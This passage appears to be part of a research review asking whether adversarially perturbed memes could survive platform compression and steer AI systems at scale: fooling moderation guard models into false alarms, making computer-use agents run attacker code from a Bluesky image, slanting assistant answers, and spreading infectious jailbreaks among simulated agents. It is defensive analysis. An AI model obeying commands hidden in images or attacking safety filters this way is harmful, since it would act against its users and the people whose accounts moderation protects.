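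WeChat weakened three of the four standard attacks more than Facebook did, even though the perturbations on WeChat were three times as large. This fits WeChat's lower quality setting. Another test suggests how much of the damage on Facebook comes from JPEG compression. Against a second classifier, ResNet-50, standard PGD succeeded 43.5% of the time after upload. Using a simulation without a separate JPEG stage raised the success rate to 60.5%, and adding that stage raised it to 88.5%.

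An image optimised for one platform works less well on others. The PGD images optimised for Facebook succeeded 93% of the time there, but only 25% of the time on WeChat and 26% on QQ. The standard versions succeeded 19.5% of the time on WeChat and 21% on QQ, so optimising for Facebook helped little there. The best results for any Facebook-optimised attack were 43% on WeChat and 46.5% on QQ. These images had a budget of 1 step, so they are not directly comparable with the stronger perturbations in the table. Still, a meme would probably lose some of its effect as it spreads from one platform to another.

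The samples are small, especially for QQ, where 8% is four images out of 50. Facebook's results are more reliable, and the gap between 45% and 93% is far too large to be due to chance.

Platforms have also changed since these tests. In *Stego Battlefield*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) uploaded ten images to each of X, Instagram and Facebook and downloaded them again. The images carried hidden pictures rather than adversarial perturbations, but the test still shows how much the platforms altered the files. X and Instagram did not compress the files further, and the hidden pictures could be recovered. Facebook compressed the files and destroyed the hidden pictures every time.

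If X treats other uploads the same way, a perturbation posted there could reach the next viewer almost intact. Ten files are too few to establish that, since a platform may treat large photographs or other formats differently. A platform's own filter might also receive the original file before compression, and then upload processing would not protect the filter.

### Survival on models the attacker has not seen

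In all the tests by Liu and colleagues, the attacker had the weights of the classifier they wanted to fool. The 93% success rate after posting to Facebook therefore measures how well the perturbation survives posting, but not whether it transfers to other classifiers, which an attack by meme would also require.

Multiplying a survival rate by a transfer rate is the wrong way to estimate the combined rate, because a perturbation can still work on the surrogate after posting but no longer transfer. In the earlier example with two linear filters, the perturbation raised the surrogate's score by 4.7 and the unseen filter's score by 0.94. Suppose a rise of 0.5 is needed to trigger either filter, and posting removes half of the perturbation's effect. The surrogate's score still rises by 2.35, which is enough to trigger it, but the unseen filter's score rises by only 0.47, which is not.

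Making a perturbation survive alteration can also help it transfer between models, and vice versa. Broad patterns survive JPEG compression better than fine ones, and they may also depend less on one model's peculiarities. An attacker who averages the calculation over altered copies of the picture improves transfer and also makes the perturbation more likely to survive alteration.

*Three-in-One* (2024) includes a small demonstration of perturbations both surviving posting and transferring to other systems. The researchers posted perturbed photographs of a user's face on Facebook, downloaded the processed versions and submitted them to two commercial image search services. Google Images returned no results, and 360 Images found no relevant photographs of the user. The demonstration did not measure a success rate, and making a search fail is easier than making it return a chosen wrong answer.

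The best numbers come from Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, who perturbed photographs so that commercial AI image editors would refuse to edit them. They used public models as surrogates and tested the images on editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI. For 48 photographs of people, they simulated what might happen to a picture after someone posts it:

| Change to the perturbed photograph | Result |
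|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 50 | No loss of effect |
| Shrinking to half size | No loss of effect |
| Simulated screenshot | No loss of effect |
| Simulated photograph of a screen | Refusal rates stayed above 80% |
| Conversion to greyscale | Lowest refusal rate about 79% |
| Square social media crop with sharpening | Lowest refusal rate about 72% |

Nasery and colleagues' images survived far harsher compression than the ones Liu and colleagues sent through Facebook, most likely because each pixel value could change by up to 16/255 of its range instead of 1/255. Some of the changes were visible at this higher limit. Nasery and colleagues also calculated their perturbations over randomly cropped, resized, blurred and compressed copies, so the tests resembled conditions the calculation had already covered.

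The results support the idea that one file can survive processing and still affect several closed systems. But the researchers simulated the changes instead of posting the pictures, and the attack only had to make the systems refuse a request. Success against Grok also varied considerably between early and mid-June, possibly because xAI updated its filter without announcing it. A perturbation may therefore stop working even if the file hasn't changed.

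Compression can weaken a perturbation's effect on a vision-language model. *PrivMark* (2026) perturbs photographs to stop models from revealing private information about them. In tests on LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model, JPEG at quality 90 preserved 84% of the main protective effect, and quality 50 preserved 49%. Shrinking the picture to 0.9 times its size preserved 96%. The perturbation also made the model refuse more questions, but compression weakened this effect more. The refusal rate was 72.7% before compression, 44.8% at quality 90 and 23.7% at quality 50, compared with 2.8% for unperturbed pictures.

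The attack in *Attention Hijacking* transferred weakly between models but held up well on the model it was made for. The paper tested it against noise, JPEG compression, rotation and cropping, and then with questions unrelated to those used to compute it. The attack still produced the planned answer about 75% of the time on average. A perturbation can therefore survive changes to the image and still be harmless to most of the models that receive it.

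Processing can also make recognition harder. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly improved three detectors' results on perturbed images. Stronger compression removed this benefit because it damaged the traces the detectors rely on. Heavy compression might therefore make a meme easier to misread even if it weakens the perturbation.

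### Screenshots, crops and repeated posts

Posting the same JPEG again does not necessarily do more damage. Suppose the first save left a block with a value of 16 for its finest pattern. If the second platform also uses a step of 16, it divides 16 by 16, gets exactly 1 and multiplies back to 16, so the picture stays the same apart from small rounding errors. A second save does more damage if it uses a different quality setting, or if the picture was resized or cropped in between. For example, cropping 3 pixels from the left edge moves every block boundary, so the second save has to encode the picture with new numbers.

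Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that a second, stronger compression can weaken even attacks optimised for Facebook's processing. They took images that had already been through Facebook and saved them again at quality 75 before giving them to ResNet-50. Success for the optimised attacks fell from 88.5% to 39.5% with PGD, from 70.5% to 21.5% with C&W, and from 76% to 49% with FGSM. They were testing compression as a defence, but a second platform could do the same thing by accident.

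The images closest to the boundary probably fail first. The rest should be sturdier, so the success rate may not fall by the same proportion with every repost. A screenshot usually resizes and recompresses the image, and when Nasery and colleagues simulated this, it did not measurably weaken the attack. Their perturbation budget was much larger than that of the images Liu and colleagues compressed twice, which could explain the difference.

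Cropping is a separate problem because it changes where the perturbation lies in the image the model receives. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) studied this in systems that find a face, cut it out and then identify the person. They used 3,000 photographs of 300 people and gave the attacker the system's own recognition model. When the attacker and the system used the same program to find and crop the face, the attacks nearly always worked. When they used different programs, the success rate fell to as low as 22%. The resizing method made relatively little difference.

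Face recognition is especially sensitive to cropping, since the system enlarges a small part of the photograph and discards the rest. A filter that examines the whole picture should be less sensitive. Even so, Croft and colleagues show that an attacker who knows a model's weights can still fail because they don't know how the system prepares its images.

Direct evidence on repeated reposting is hard to find. Liu and colleagues uploaded each image once, and Nasery and colleagues tested most changes separately. Both groups concentrated on JPEG, although many websites now deliver pictures as WebP or AVIF. Like JPEG, these formats divide pictures into blocks and round the numbers that describe them, so they should also remove fine patterns. But their blocks and rounding rules differ from JPEG's, so survival rates for one format may not apply to another.

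### What captions change

Most of the images in these experiments are ordinary photographs, whereas memes usually contain text. Zhang and colleagues found that prominent text made commercial vision-language models harder to fool, so their pictures of medicine packages needed a budget of 32/255, while 8/255 was typically enough for natural photographs. Even at 32/255, the models' answers often included the original text.

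Caption letters are hard to hide with a small perturbation. If the letters are black, with a value of 0, on a white bar, with a value of 255, an attacker with a budget of 8 can lighten the letters to 8 and darken the bar to 247, which leaves a difference of 239. With a budget of 32, the difference is still 191. People can still read the words easily, and the model probably can too. By contrast, the texture of fur or skin often consists of differences of only a few steps, which a small perturbation can cover or imitate.

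The white bar also limits the changes an attacker can make. White pixels are already at the maximum value of 255, so with a budget of 8/255 each value has only 9 possible settings instead of 17. JPEG also rounds away fine patterns most easily in flat areas. A larger budget makes the change easier to see, because speckles stand out more on a plain background than in grass or fur. A budget of 32/255 allows changes of about an eighth of the full brightness range, though some viewers may mistake these for the compression damage common in old memes.

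Perturbing only the picture, and not the words, may not work either. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed only the photograph in screenshots of news articles, the attack failed on every model they tested. It worked better when they perturbed the whole screenshot of an article about a drug arrest towards a photograph of Elon Musk. Asked whom the article was about, Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named Musk in all five attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick did not name Musk, but they also failed to recognise the person in the article.

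A second article named the right person in its headline, which should have made the attack harder. Yet every model except Llama 4 Maverick named Musk in every attempt. Readable text can therefore help a model identify someone, but the model may not use it. The question also matters, because when the researchers asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline, looked up the full article and gave the correct name.

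A caption helps in this way only if the system uses the words. A classifier trained to detect nudity may process the caption only as part of the picture, without using what it says.

Many memes also get a new caption after someone has shared the picture. If the attacker perturbed the template first, the new text covers part of the perturbation. In the linear example, covering a fifth of the inputs would reduce the rise in the first filter's score from 4.7 to about 3.8, which might not matter. Adding a bar above the picture could do more damage. Suppose a picture of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels gets a bar 250 pixels high, and a classifier resizes the result to 224 × 224 pixels. The original picture then fills only 179 of the 224 rows, so the perturbation reaches the classifier squashed vertically and in a different position. Nasery and colleagues did not simulate new captions, so their high survival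 rates may not apply to a template that users keep recaptioning.

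## Could harmless memes be made to trigger moderation systems?

A perturbed meme that survives posting will often reach a moderation system next. Most research on attacks against these systems concerns harmful pictures that get past them. Memes are better suited to causing false alarms, in which the system treats a harmless picture as a violation, because people share harmless pictures freely and have no reason to suspect them.

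Researchers can reliably cause false alarms if they have the target system's weights. In the published test closest to a mass attack, perturbed photographs of everyday scenes triggered the guard model they were made for about 76% to 86% of the time, but triggered other guard models less than 4% of the time.

### How a platform judges a picture

The simplest method is to match uploads against known files. A platform keeps a list of perceptual hashes, short strings of bits calculated from pictures that reviewers have judged illegal or harmful. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The platform calculates the hash of each upload, counts the bits that differ from each entry on the list, and reports a match if few enough differ. According to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), more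 than 70 companies use Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which produces 1,152-bit hashes. Meta's PDQ produces 256-bit hashes, and the hashes of two unrelated pictures typically differ in about half their bits.

An attacker can force a false match. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), researchers altered a photograph of a protest march until Apple's NeuralHash gave it the same hash as an unrelated picture. They warned that such images, spread across many devices, could frame innocent users or flood the system with false alarms. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) notes similar attacks on PhotoDNA and PDQ. Companies that use the same hash function and list would all get the same false match, so the attack would not have to transfer between models. But the attacker would need to know a hash on the list, and anyone who looked at the picture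 would see the match was wrong.

Matching works only on known pictures, so platforms also use classifiers. Of the three commercial services in *Old Tricks, New Models*, OpenAI's returns a yes-or-no result and a score for each category, Amazon's returns labels with confidence scores, and Google's rates five categories from very unlikely to very likely. OpenAI's service checks pictures for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but checks only text for hate. An attacker who wanted all three services to raise the same false alarm would therefore have to choose a category they all check, such as violence.

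Guard models classify a picture and its text together, following written rules. *LlavaGuard* (2024) describes one that gives a verdict, a category and a written reason. The operator can change its rules. People who checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with 88% of them. *ShieldVLM* (2025) describes another, which looks for harm that arises only when the picture and text are combined, such as a threat made by pairing a harmless photograph with a harmless sentence.

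Human reviewers can correct errors by all these systems, but platforms are relying less on human reviewers. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of requests in some categories by the end of the year.

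### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm may mean one rejected request for someone using an AI service, but on a social network it can mean losing an account. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple who taught English to nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for fraud and deception, rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not request another review. Another user lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over, and she recovered them only after the *New York Times* intervened.

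The timing of a mistaken suspension also matters. During a day of protest in October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes. Meta later said its automated protections had made a mistake. Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that in June, the Board had expressed "due process concerns" about account bans.

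Meta says that its newer AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, and that older tools banned the five accounts the *New York Times* asked about. None of these cases involved an adversarial image, but they show what could happen to people who share one if a system acts on its own decision and another automated system handles the appeal. Meta's figure may be accurate for ordinary posts, but it does not measure how accurate the tools are on images altered to cause errors.

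### From a useless goal to a published attack

In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) wrote in a footnote that making their moderation model flag a safe conversation "does not seem to be a useful goal". They tested only attacks that made harmful content appear safe.

Other researchers had already described ways to deny people a service by triggering false alarms rather than overloading its computers. *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) presented perturbed images that made assistants refuse harmless questions. A company might use such images against its competitors. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) described a similar attack on text safeguards.

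In a paper presented in August 2026, Shi and colleagues applied the idea to guard models that check pictures. In their scenario, unsuspecting users submit the perturbed pictures with their own requests, so each picture has to trigger the guard whatever the user writes.

### Moving a picture towards unsafe content

An attacker could calculate a perturbation that makes the guard answer "unsafe" to every question on a list of likely ones. But the perturbation may depend on the wording of those questions and fail when a user asks something else.

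The attacker could instead ignore the text and move the picture's embedding towards that of an unsafe picture. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a guard tends to reject a request if either the picture or the text alone looks unsafe enough. The weakness of this approach is that the perturbation may copy the colours, textures and objects of that one unsafe picture without copying whatever makes the guard treat it as unsafe.

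Shi and colleagues instead moved each harmless picture's embedding towards those of a varied collection of unsafe pictures. Suppose each unsafe picture's embedding is the sum of a shared part and an individual part. If the individual parts point in unrelated directions, averaging over many pictures mostly cancels them and leaves the shared part. The actual method gives more weight to the unsafe pictures nearest the harmless one, but the principle is similar. It also checks the guard's verdict on sample questions during the calculation, because a picture could move towards the unsafe ones without changing the verdict.

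This explanation may be incomplete. In the *LlavaGuard* tests, Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged fewer than 1% of unsafe pictures. Yet the harmless pictures that Shi and colleagues perturbed triggered it 75% to 78% of the time when submitted without text. The two tests used different pictures, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the perturbed pictures may exploit weaknesses in the guard that ordinary unsafe pictures do not.

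### Four guards and two hundred photographs

Shi and colleagues attacked four guards whose weights are public: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LlavaGuard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. They took 100 photographs from each of two public collections of everyday scenes. One of them, TextVQA, was designed for questions about text in pictures, such as shop signs.

To imitate real users, the researchers had a language model write ten requests for each photograph. They did not use any of these requests to calculate the perturbation. For a picture of a small teal van, the requests included painting it red, removing the background and guessing the country. The table shows the share of these requests that each guard wrongly rejected for the TextVQA photographs.

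| Guard attacked | Budget of 8/255 | Budget of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4% | 82.8% |
| LlavaGuard | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard | 80.6% | 85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4% | 75.6% |

Results for the other collection were within four percentage points of these, so text in the scene did not obviously protect the guards. A large caption across a meme might have a different effect from a shop sign.

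Halving the budget reduced the attack's success by only about two to five points, but the budget mattered much more in the tests of commercial assistants. One likely reason is that an attacker with the target's weights can use every small change efficiently, while an attacker who relies on transfer wastes much of the budget on changes that affect only the surrogate.

Not knowing the user's request made the attack only a little weaker. At the larger budget, Llama Guard 3 Vision rejected 98.9% of the requests used to calculate the attack and 82.8% of new ones. The 2024 method for making assistants refuse, which the researchers adapted to guards, caused rejections for 96.5% of the requests used and 68.7% of new ones. Moving each picture towards a single unsafe one succeeded on 59.2% of new requests.

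The attacker could also choose which violation the system falsely reported. Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled harmless photographs as violent crime in 80.6% of attempts and as sex-related crime in 79.8%. LlavaGuard gave the chosen label about 77% of the time in two similar tests. The category matters because an operator may delete a picture for one violation but suspend the user or alert the authorities for another.

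The perturbations also withstood some processing. At a budget of 8/255, JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 71.2%, and two kinds of blurring reduced it to 67.0% and 61.4%. This is not surprising, because the perturbations that Facebook's processing weakened most in earlier tests were much smaller. Shi and colleagues did not upload the pictures to a social network or add new captions.

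They call the changes imperceptible based on sample pictures and a computed measure of visual difference, rather than a test with viewers. By that measure, the pictures with the larger budget differed from the originals by about 50% more than those with the smaller one.

### Ordinary false alarms

Before any attack, the four guards wrongly rejected between 0% and 0.4% of requests. These low rates do not show that guards seldom raise false alarms. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that Shi and colleagues had removed the photographs that a guard flagged as unsafe and replaced any request that caused a false alarm when paired with the original picture. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the perturbation, but it removed the guards' ordinary errors from the results.

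Chi and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 Vision had a false alarm rate of 5.2% when checking requests in Meta's internal test set. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmless requests a day and its guard wrongly rejects 5.2% of them, or 520. If a perturbed meme appears in 100 of those requests and triggers the guard in 80, wrongful rejections rise to about 595 a day. An operator who watches only the total might not notice the attack, even though the guard rejected most requests containing the meme.

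### Why the pictures failed on other guards

When Shi and colleagues tried pictures made to trigger one guard on the other three, the success rate was only 0.7% to 3.7%. For instance, pictures made for Llama Guard 3 Vision triggered LlavaGuard 0.9% of the time, so at most 0.9% of those attempts can have made all four guards fail at once.

The researchers regard this as an advantage because a company attacking a competitor would not want the pictures to trigger its own guard too. Someone who wanted a meme to make every system fail would have the opposite aim and design the attack differently.

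Transfer was low here but much higher to commercial assistants, largely because the attacks were designed differently. The attacks on commercial assistants used several public encoders as surrogates and kept what worked on all of them. Shi and colleagues computed each picture using one guard, including its final verdict, and had no reason to avoid relying on that guard's peculiarities. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues showed how much better an attack can transfer when it is built to do so.

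A perturbation that changes what an image appears to show will trigger a moderation system only if the apparent content breaks that system's rules. A perturbation that works partly by changing one system's verdict directly may behave more like an image jailbreak, which rarely transfers to other models.

Shi and colleagues attribute the low transfer to the guards' different vision encoders, but that cannot easily explain why the attack transferred poorly between ShieldVLM and Qwen-Guard. ShieldVLM is based on Qwen2.5-VL, a public vision-language model, and Shi and colleagues say that Qwen-Guard comes from the same family. Later training may have made the two encoders less alike, or the perturbations may have depended on other parts of the guards.

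The low figures come from one attack that its designers did not want to transfer, so they do not rule out false alarms that transfer. Nasery and colleagues used only public surrogates to perturb photographs so that commercial image editors refused to edit them, which is a similar kind of error. But those editors are not social media filters, and a platform would not necessarily remove a picture that an editor refuses to edit.

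### Services that use the same public guard

Even if attacks rarely transfer between guard models, a service that runs a public one unchanged has little protection, because an attacker can download the same weights and develop the attack directly against that model.

If 30 companies use that guard, they all have the same weakness. Their copies should nearly always give the same result for the same file and request, provided the companies prepare the image in the same way. One perturbed picture could then cause rejections at all 30, while services with other guards accepted it.

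The services may still resize pictures differently, change the guard's rules or train it further on their own data. Differences in how pictures are prepared can weaken an attack considerably, as Croft and colleagues found with cropping in face recognition. It is unclear whether such differences would provide reliable protection, because Shi and colleagues did not test how much a company would have to change to block the attack.

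Large social networks use their own private systems, so these results do not establish that a meme could trigger their filters. Smaller services that adopt a free guard without changing it are most clearly at risk. If such a service uses the guard to suspend users as well as reject requests, someone who innocently submits the same meme several times could lose their account.

### What earlier tests on hateful memes found

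A 2021 study of memes already showed the risk from reused public components. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues tested classifiers that label memes as hateful or not. They used Facebook's Hateful Memes collection, in which the meaning often depends on the picture and caption together, so the same caption may be harmless with one picture and hateful with another.

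Attackers with partial knowledge of the system caused errors in about 45% of cases by changing only the picture. They had either the classifier's training data or a public object detector that the classifier's developers had reused without further training. Changing both picture and text raised the error rate to as much as 73%. With full access, changes to the picture caused errors in 98% of cases, while attackers who had only unrelated public classifiers caused errors in 12% to 17%. Random noise of the same strength caused errors in 5% to 8%.

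Evtimov and colleagues' success rates combine false alarms with hateful memes that passed as harmless. The classifiers correctly labelled only 60% to 70% of unaltered memes, and the success rates cover only those correctly labelled memes. The perturbations were also allowed to be large, up to about a tenth of the brightness range.

Later studies have tested newer detectors, often with simpler changes. In *HateProof*, Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023) found that people who knew little about a hateful-meme detector could still mislead it with very simple edits. *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (2025) tested a detector that uses a more recent vision-language model by adding random black and white pixels to the memes. The detector lost only a little accuracy, but random pixels are a much weaker test than a calculated perturbation.

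*UnsafeBench* (2024) included calculated perturbations in its tests of eight image safety classifiers, three of them vision-language models. It also notes that because vision-language models answer in words, a perturbation that pushes one away from "safe" may produce an answer unrelated to safety. The meme would still cause a false alarm if the platform blocks every picture without a clear verdict.

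## Could a shared image steer an AI assistant or agent?

An agent that misreads a meme can do more damage than a platform's filter, which may remove a post, or an assistant, which gives a wrong answer, because the agent acts on a computer with its user's permissions. If an assistant mistakes a cheap watch for a Rolex, the user can still check it before paying, but a shopping agent may already have bought it.

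An attacker can also design a perturbation to make an agent's model write a particular command rather than misdescribe a picture. The agent's software then carries out the command. This resembles an image jailbreak, which rarely works on models other than the one it was designed for because the connectors between vision encoders and language models differ. Attacks on agents have followed much the same pattern, succeeding nearly 100% of the time on models whose weights the attacker has and far less often on most others.

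### A picture in a Bluesky feed

In *MIP against Agent* (2025), Aichberger, Paren and colleagues attacked agents that operate a Windows computer. At each step, such an agent takes a screenshot, and a program called a screen parser numbers and lists the buttons, icons and text in it. A vision-language model, here one of Meta's open Llama 3.2 models, receives the user's request, the list and the numbered screenshot, and writes the next action as a few lines of code. The agent then runs the code, which might click a button or type some text.

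The attacker controlled only one picture on the screen, either the desktop wallpaper or the image in a post on Bluesky, a social network. The perturbed area covered about a seventh of the screenshot. The perturbation budget was 25/255, about three times the common 8/255, although the researchers weakened the wallpaper's perturbation towards the edges. They wanted the model to write a short program that either filled the computer's memory with junk or opened a pornographic website. An attempt counted as a success only if the model wrote the program exactly.

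Perturbations calculated for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair. At the model's most predictable setting, they also worked on 57% to 100% of new requests, but they never worked on a new screenshot. A social media feed changes from visit to visit, so these perturbations would have been useless in practice. The researchers then calculated perturbations for 12 requests and 12 screenshots together and tested them on 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots.

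The table shows how often the planned program appeared. The first figure is for a temperature of 0, where the model always outputs the most likely next piece of text, and the second is for a temperature of 1, where its output is more random.

| Picture and planned program | New requests and screens | New requests, screens and parser |
|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper, fill the memory | 100% / 89% | 59% / 36% |
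| Wallpaper, open the website | 100% / 90% | 40% / 24% |
| Bluesky post, fill the memory | 100% / 75% | 62% / 29% |
| Bluesky post, open the website | 100% / 84% | 98% / 71% |

The last column shows results for agents with a screen parser that the researchers had not used in the calculation. A different parser finds different items on the screen and describes them differently, so the model receives different text and a screenshot with different numbering. The attack was less reliable against these agents but still often worked.

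The low temperature is probably more realistic. In another test, the agent started from an empty desktop and had to open Bluesky and summarise the latest posts. At a temperature of 1, it failed to reach the site in four out of five attempts. At a temperature of 0, when the agent reached the site on its own and then encountered the perturbed picture on a new screen, it wrote the memory program 67% of the time and the website program 42% of the time.

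These tests favoured the attacker in two ways. The perturbed post was always first in the feed, and the researchers placed the picture directly on the screenshots, so it did not go through Bluesky's upload processing.

### The model that was left out

Aichberger and colleagues also made a single wallpaper for three Llama 3.2 models. On new requests and screens, it worked every time on all three at a temperature of 0, and at least 93% of the time at a temperature of 1. They then tried it on a fourth model from the same series, which they had not used to make it. The wallpaper never worked on that model, at any temperature, on old or new requests and screens, even though one of the first three models is a version of the fourth with further training. It made the planned program slightly more likely, but not likely enough for the model to write it.

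This failure matters more for an attack by meme than any of the success rates. An attacker can prepare for unknown requests and screens by calculating the perturbation over many examples, because new requests and screens tend to resemble old ones. Calculating it over several models did not make it work on an unknown model, even when they included three of the models most closely related to it. The attacker could add every model with public weights to the calculation, but many of the most capable agents run on models whose weights are private.

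Aichberger and colleagues argue that the danger remains serious because, if agents had hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. The arithmetic is correct, but the successes would not be spread evenly. Suppose a million agents encounter the picture and 2% of them run one of the three models. Nearly all of those 20,000 might run the attacker's program, while the other 980,000 would be unaffected. If none of the agents ran one of those models, the attack would fail completely. The damage therefore depends mostly on how many people use the same public model.

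Making one image work on more models may also weaken the attack. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) tested a single image made to influence the choices of three open models with different designs. Its success rate was about 5 to 7 percentage points lower on Qwen3-VL, and more than 20 points lower on Kimi-VL, than that of images made for each model separately. Combining the three Llama models did not weaken the attack in this way, perhaps because they are so alike.

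### Changing what an agent chooses

An attacker can target a web agent without taking over the whole computer. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents click on a particular item on a web page, such as a product, a holiday let or a tutor. The attacker controlled only the item's picture, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and had access to the agent's model and code when calculating the perturbation. The researchers swapped in the altered pictures inside their own browser and never uploaded them to the 13 public websites they used.

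The results cover only cases in which the agent would normally have chosen something else. Across 2,250 tasks, agents clicked on the attacker's item 91.9% of the time on average, compared with 17.4% under the best earlier attack. Agents that chose the item usually completed the purchase or booking.

Han and colleagues then tried the pictures on models they had not used in the calculation. The attack still worked 81% to 94% of the time on closely related models, such as the next version of the same model, but only 4.5% to 24% of the time on models from other families.

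The high rates on close relatives seem to conflict with the complete failure on the fourth Llama model. One possible reason is the length of the text the attacker needs. Models write in short pieces called tokens, and the memory program was 33 tokens long, while Han and colleagues needed to control only about 10 on average. If a perturbation gave each token an independent 95% chance of being right, 10 tokens would all be right 60% of the time and 33 tokens only 18% of the time. A slightly weaker effect on a new model would therefore lower the success rate of a long command much more than that of a click.

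Even attacks that aim for a specific click seldom transfer between less similar models. *MissClick* (2026) tested two models that choose where on a screen to click. Images made for one model caused the other to click on the attacker's chosen spot in 3.4% of cases in one direction and 8.7% in the other. They caused a wrong click of any kind in 17% and 39% of cases, respectively.

Making agents misread a picture may be a better way to influence many of them than forcing them to follow a hidden command. By perturbing a picture so that models would read it as a Rolex, researchers at ETH Zurich got every commercial model they tested to prefer a cheap watch to an expensive one. A shopping agent that uses one of those models could buy the cheaper watch while following its user's request, without any hidden command. But this gives the attacker much less control, because the user's request determines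 whether the misreading matters. If an agent is comparing watches, what a meme on the same page shows is irrelevant.

### Slanting an assistant's answers

An assistant that takes no actions can still influence its user. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one at ETH Zurich, made perturbations that change the tone or slant of a model's answers but leave it able to describe the picture. In one example, a user shares a chart of a steep fall in a share price and asks how it might affect investors. Given the original chart, the model warns that they may lose confidence, but given a perturbed one, it suggests that the fall could be an opportunity to buy.

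A slanted answer could be harder to notice than a misidentification. Someone who asks about a picture of a cat and gets an answer about a dog knows that something has gone wrong, but a slanted answer that identifies the picture correctly looks like an ordinary opinion.

The researchers tested 12 such goals on three open models, using 15 photographs and a perturbation budget of 32/255. They wrote 100 questions about each photograph and kept 60% of them for testing. The table gives the share of answers that met each goal, first for the original photographs and then for the perturbed ones.

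| Goal | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18% → 44% | 13% → 41% | 11% → 43% |
| Negative tone | 16% → 33% | 3% → 5% | 26% → 18% |
| Republican slant | 0% → 45% | 0% → 18% | 0% → 27% |
| Democratic slant | 0% → 38% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 37% |
| Promotion of an investment | 0% → 51% | 0% → 33% | 0% → 49% |
| Attacker's web link | 0% → 22% | 0% → 25% | 0% → 31% |

The perturbations achieved most of their goals on fewer than half the questions, and the attempt to make InstructBLIP more negative had the opposite effect. However, a perturbation sometimes worked better than a written instruction. LLaVA answered in Spanish 1% of the time when the researchers asked it to in writing, but 21% of the time when they used a perturbed image instead. Zhang and colleagues suspect that LLaVA's later training suppressed abilities that its underlying language model still has.

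The effect partly transferred to other open models. Images made on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of positive answers from 13% to 47% on LLaVA and from 11% to 31% on InstructBLIP. The LLaVA figure is suspicious because it is higher than the 41% for images made on LLaVA itself. The researchers saved ten versions of each image and reported whichever worked best, so the transfer rates are probably higher than an attacker would get if they had to release one version without testing it on the target.

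The images had no useful effect on the tone of GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the test. Positive answers fell from 28% to 23%, and negative ones rose from 5% to 6%. Ordinary JPEG compression also brought MiniGPT-4's rates of positive and negative answers back to roughly those for unaltered photographs, despite the large perturbation budget. A version with a patch withstood compression much better, but people would notice the patch. This evidence gives little reason to expect that one posted meme could slant the answers of several companies' assistants.

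### A million simulated agents

The best-known study of a mass attack on agents, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), simulated groups of agents that chat in pairs. Each agent had a memory of recent conversations and an album of up to ten recent images. In every round, half the agents each chose an image from their album and sent it to a partner with a question. The partner answered and added the image to its own album.

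The researchers computed an image that agents would nearly always choose from the album and that would make both partners write a particular harmful sentence. The image then spread without further help. In the largest simulation, with about a million agents, almost all had written the sentence after 27 to 31 rounds. The researchers started that simulation with the image planted in 1,024 agents to save computing time. In smaller groups, they planted it in a single agent, and the image still reached nearly all the others.

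They described the spread with an equation used for infectious diseases. Write c for the share of agents that have the image, β for the chance that an agent with the image passes it on when it asks a question, and γ for the chance that an agent loses the image in a given round, for example because newer pictures have pushed it out of the album. Then c changes at the rate

βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

The first term is halved because only half the agents ask questions in each round. At first, when c is tiny, each agent with the image passes it to about β/2 others per round and loses it with probability γ. The image therefore spreads only if β is greater than 2γ, and it eventually reaches a share of 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.9, it reaches 78% of the agents if γ = 0.1 but dies out if γ = 0.5.

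All the agents in the main simulations ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5, and the attacker had its weights. Suppose only a fraction s of the agents run that model, and the rest neither keep the image nor pass it on. An agent with the image then meets a susceptible partner only a fraction s of the time, so the image dies out unless β × s > 2γ. With the same β and γ as before, this means more than 22% of the agents must run the targeted model.

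Gu and colleagues tested a mixed group in which half the agents ran LLaVA-1.5 and half ran InstructBLIP. The image infected almost all of them, but the researchers had calculated it using both models. One image can therefore work against two known models, as the Llama wallpaper did against three, but this experiment did not test a model the attacker had not included.

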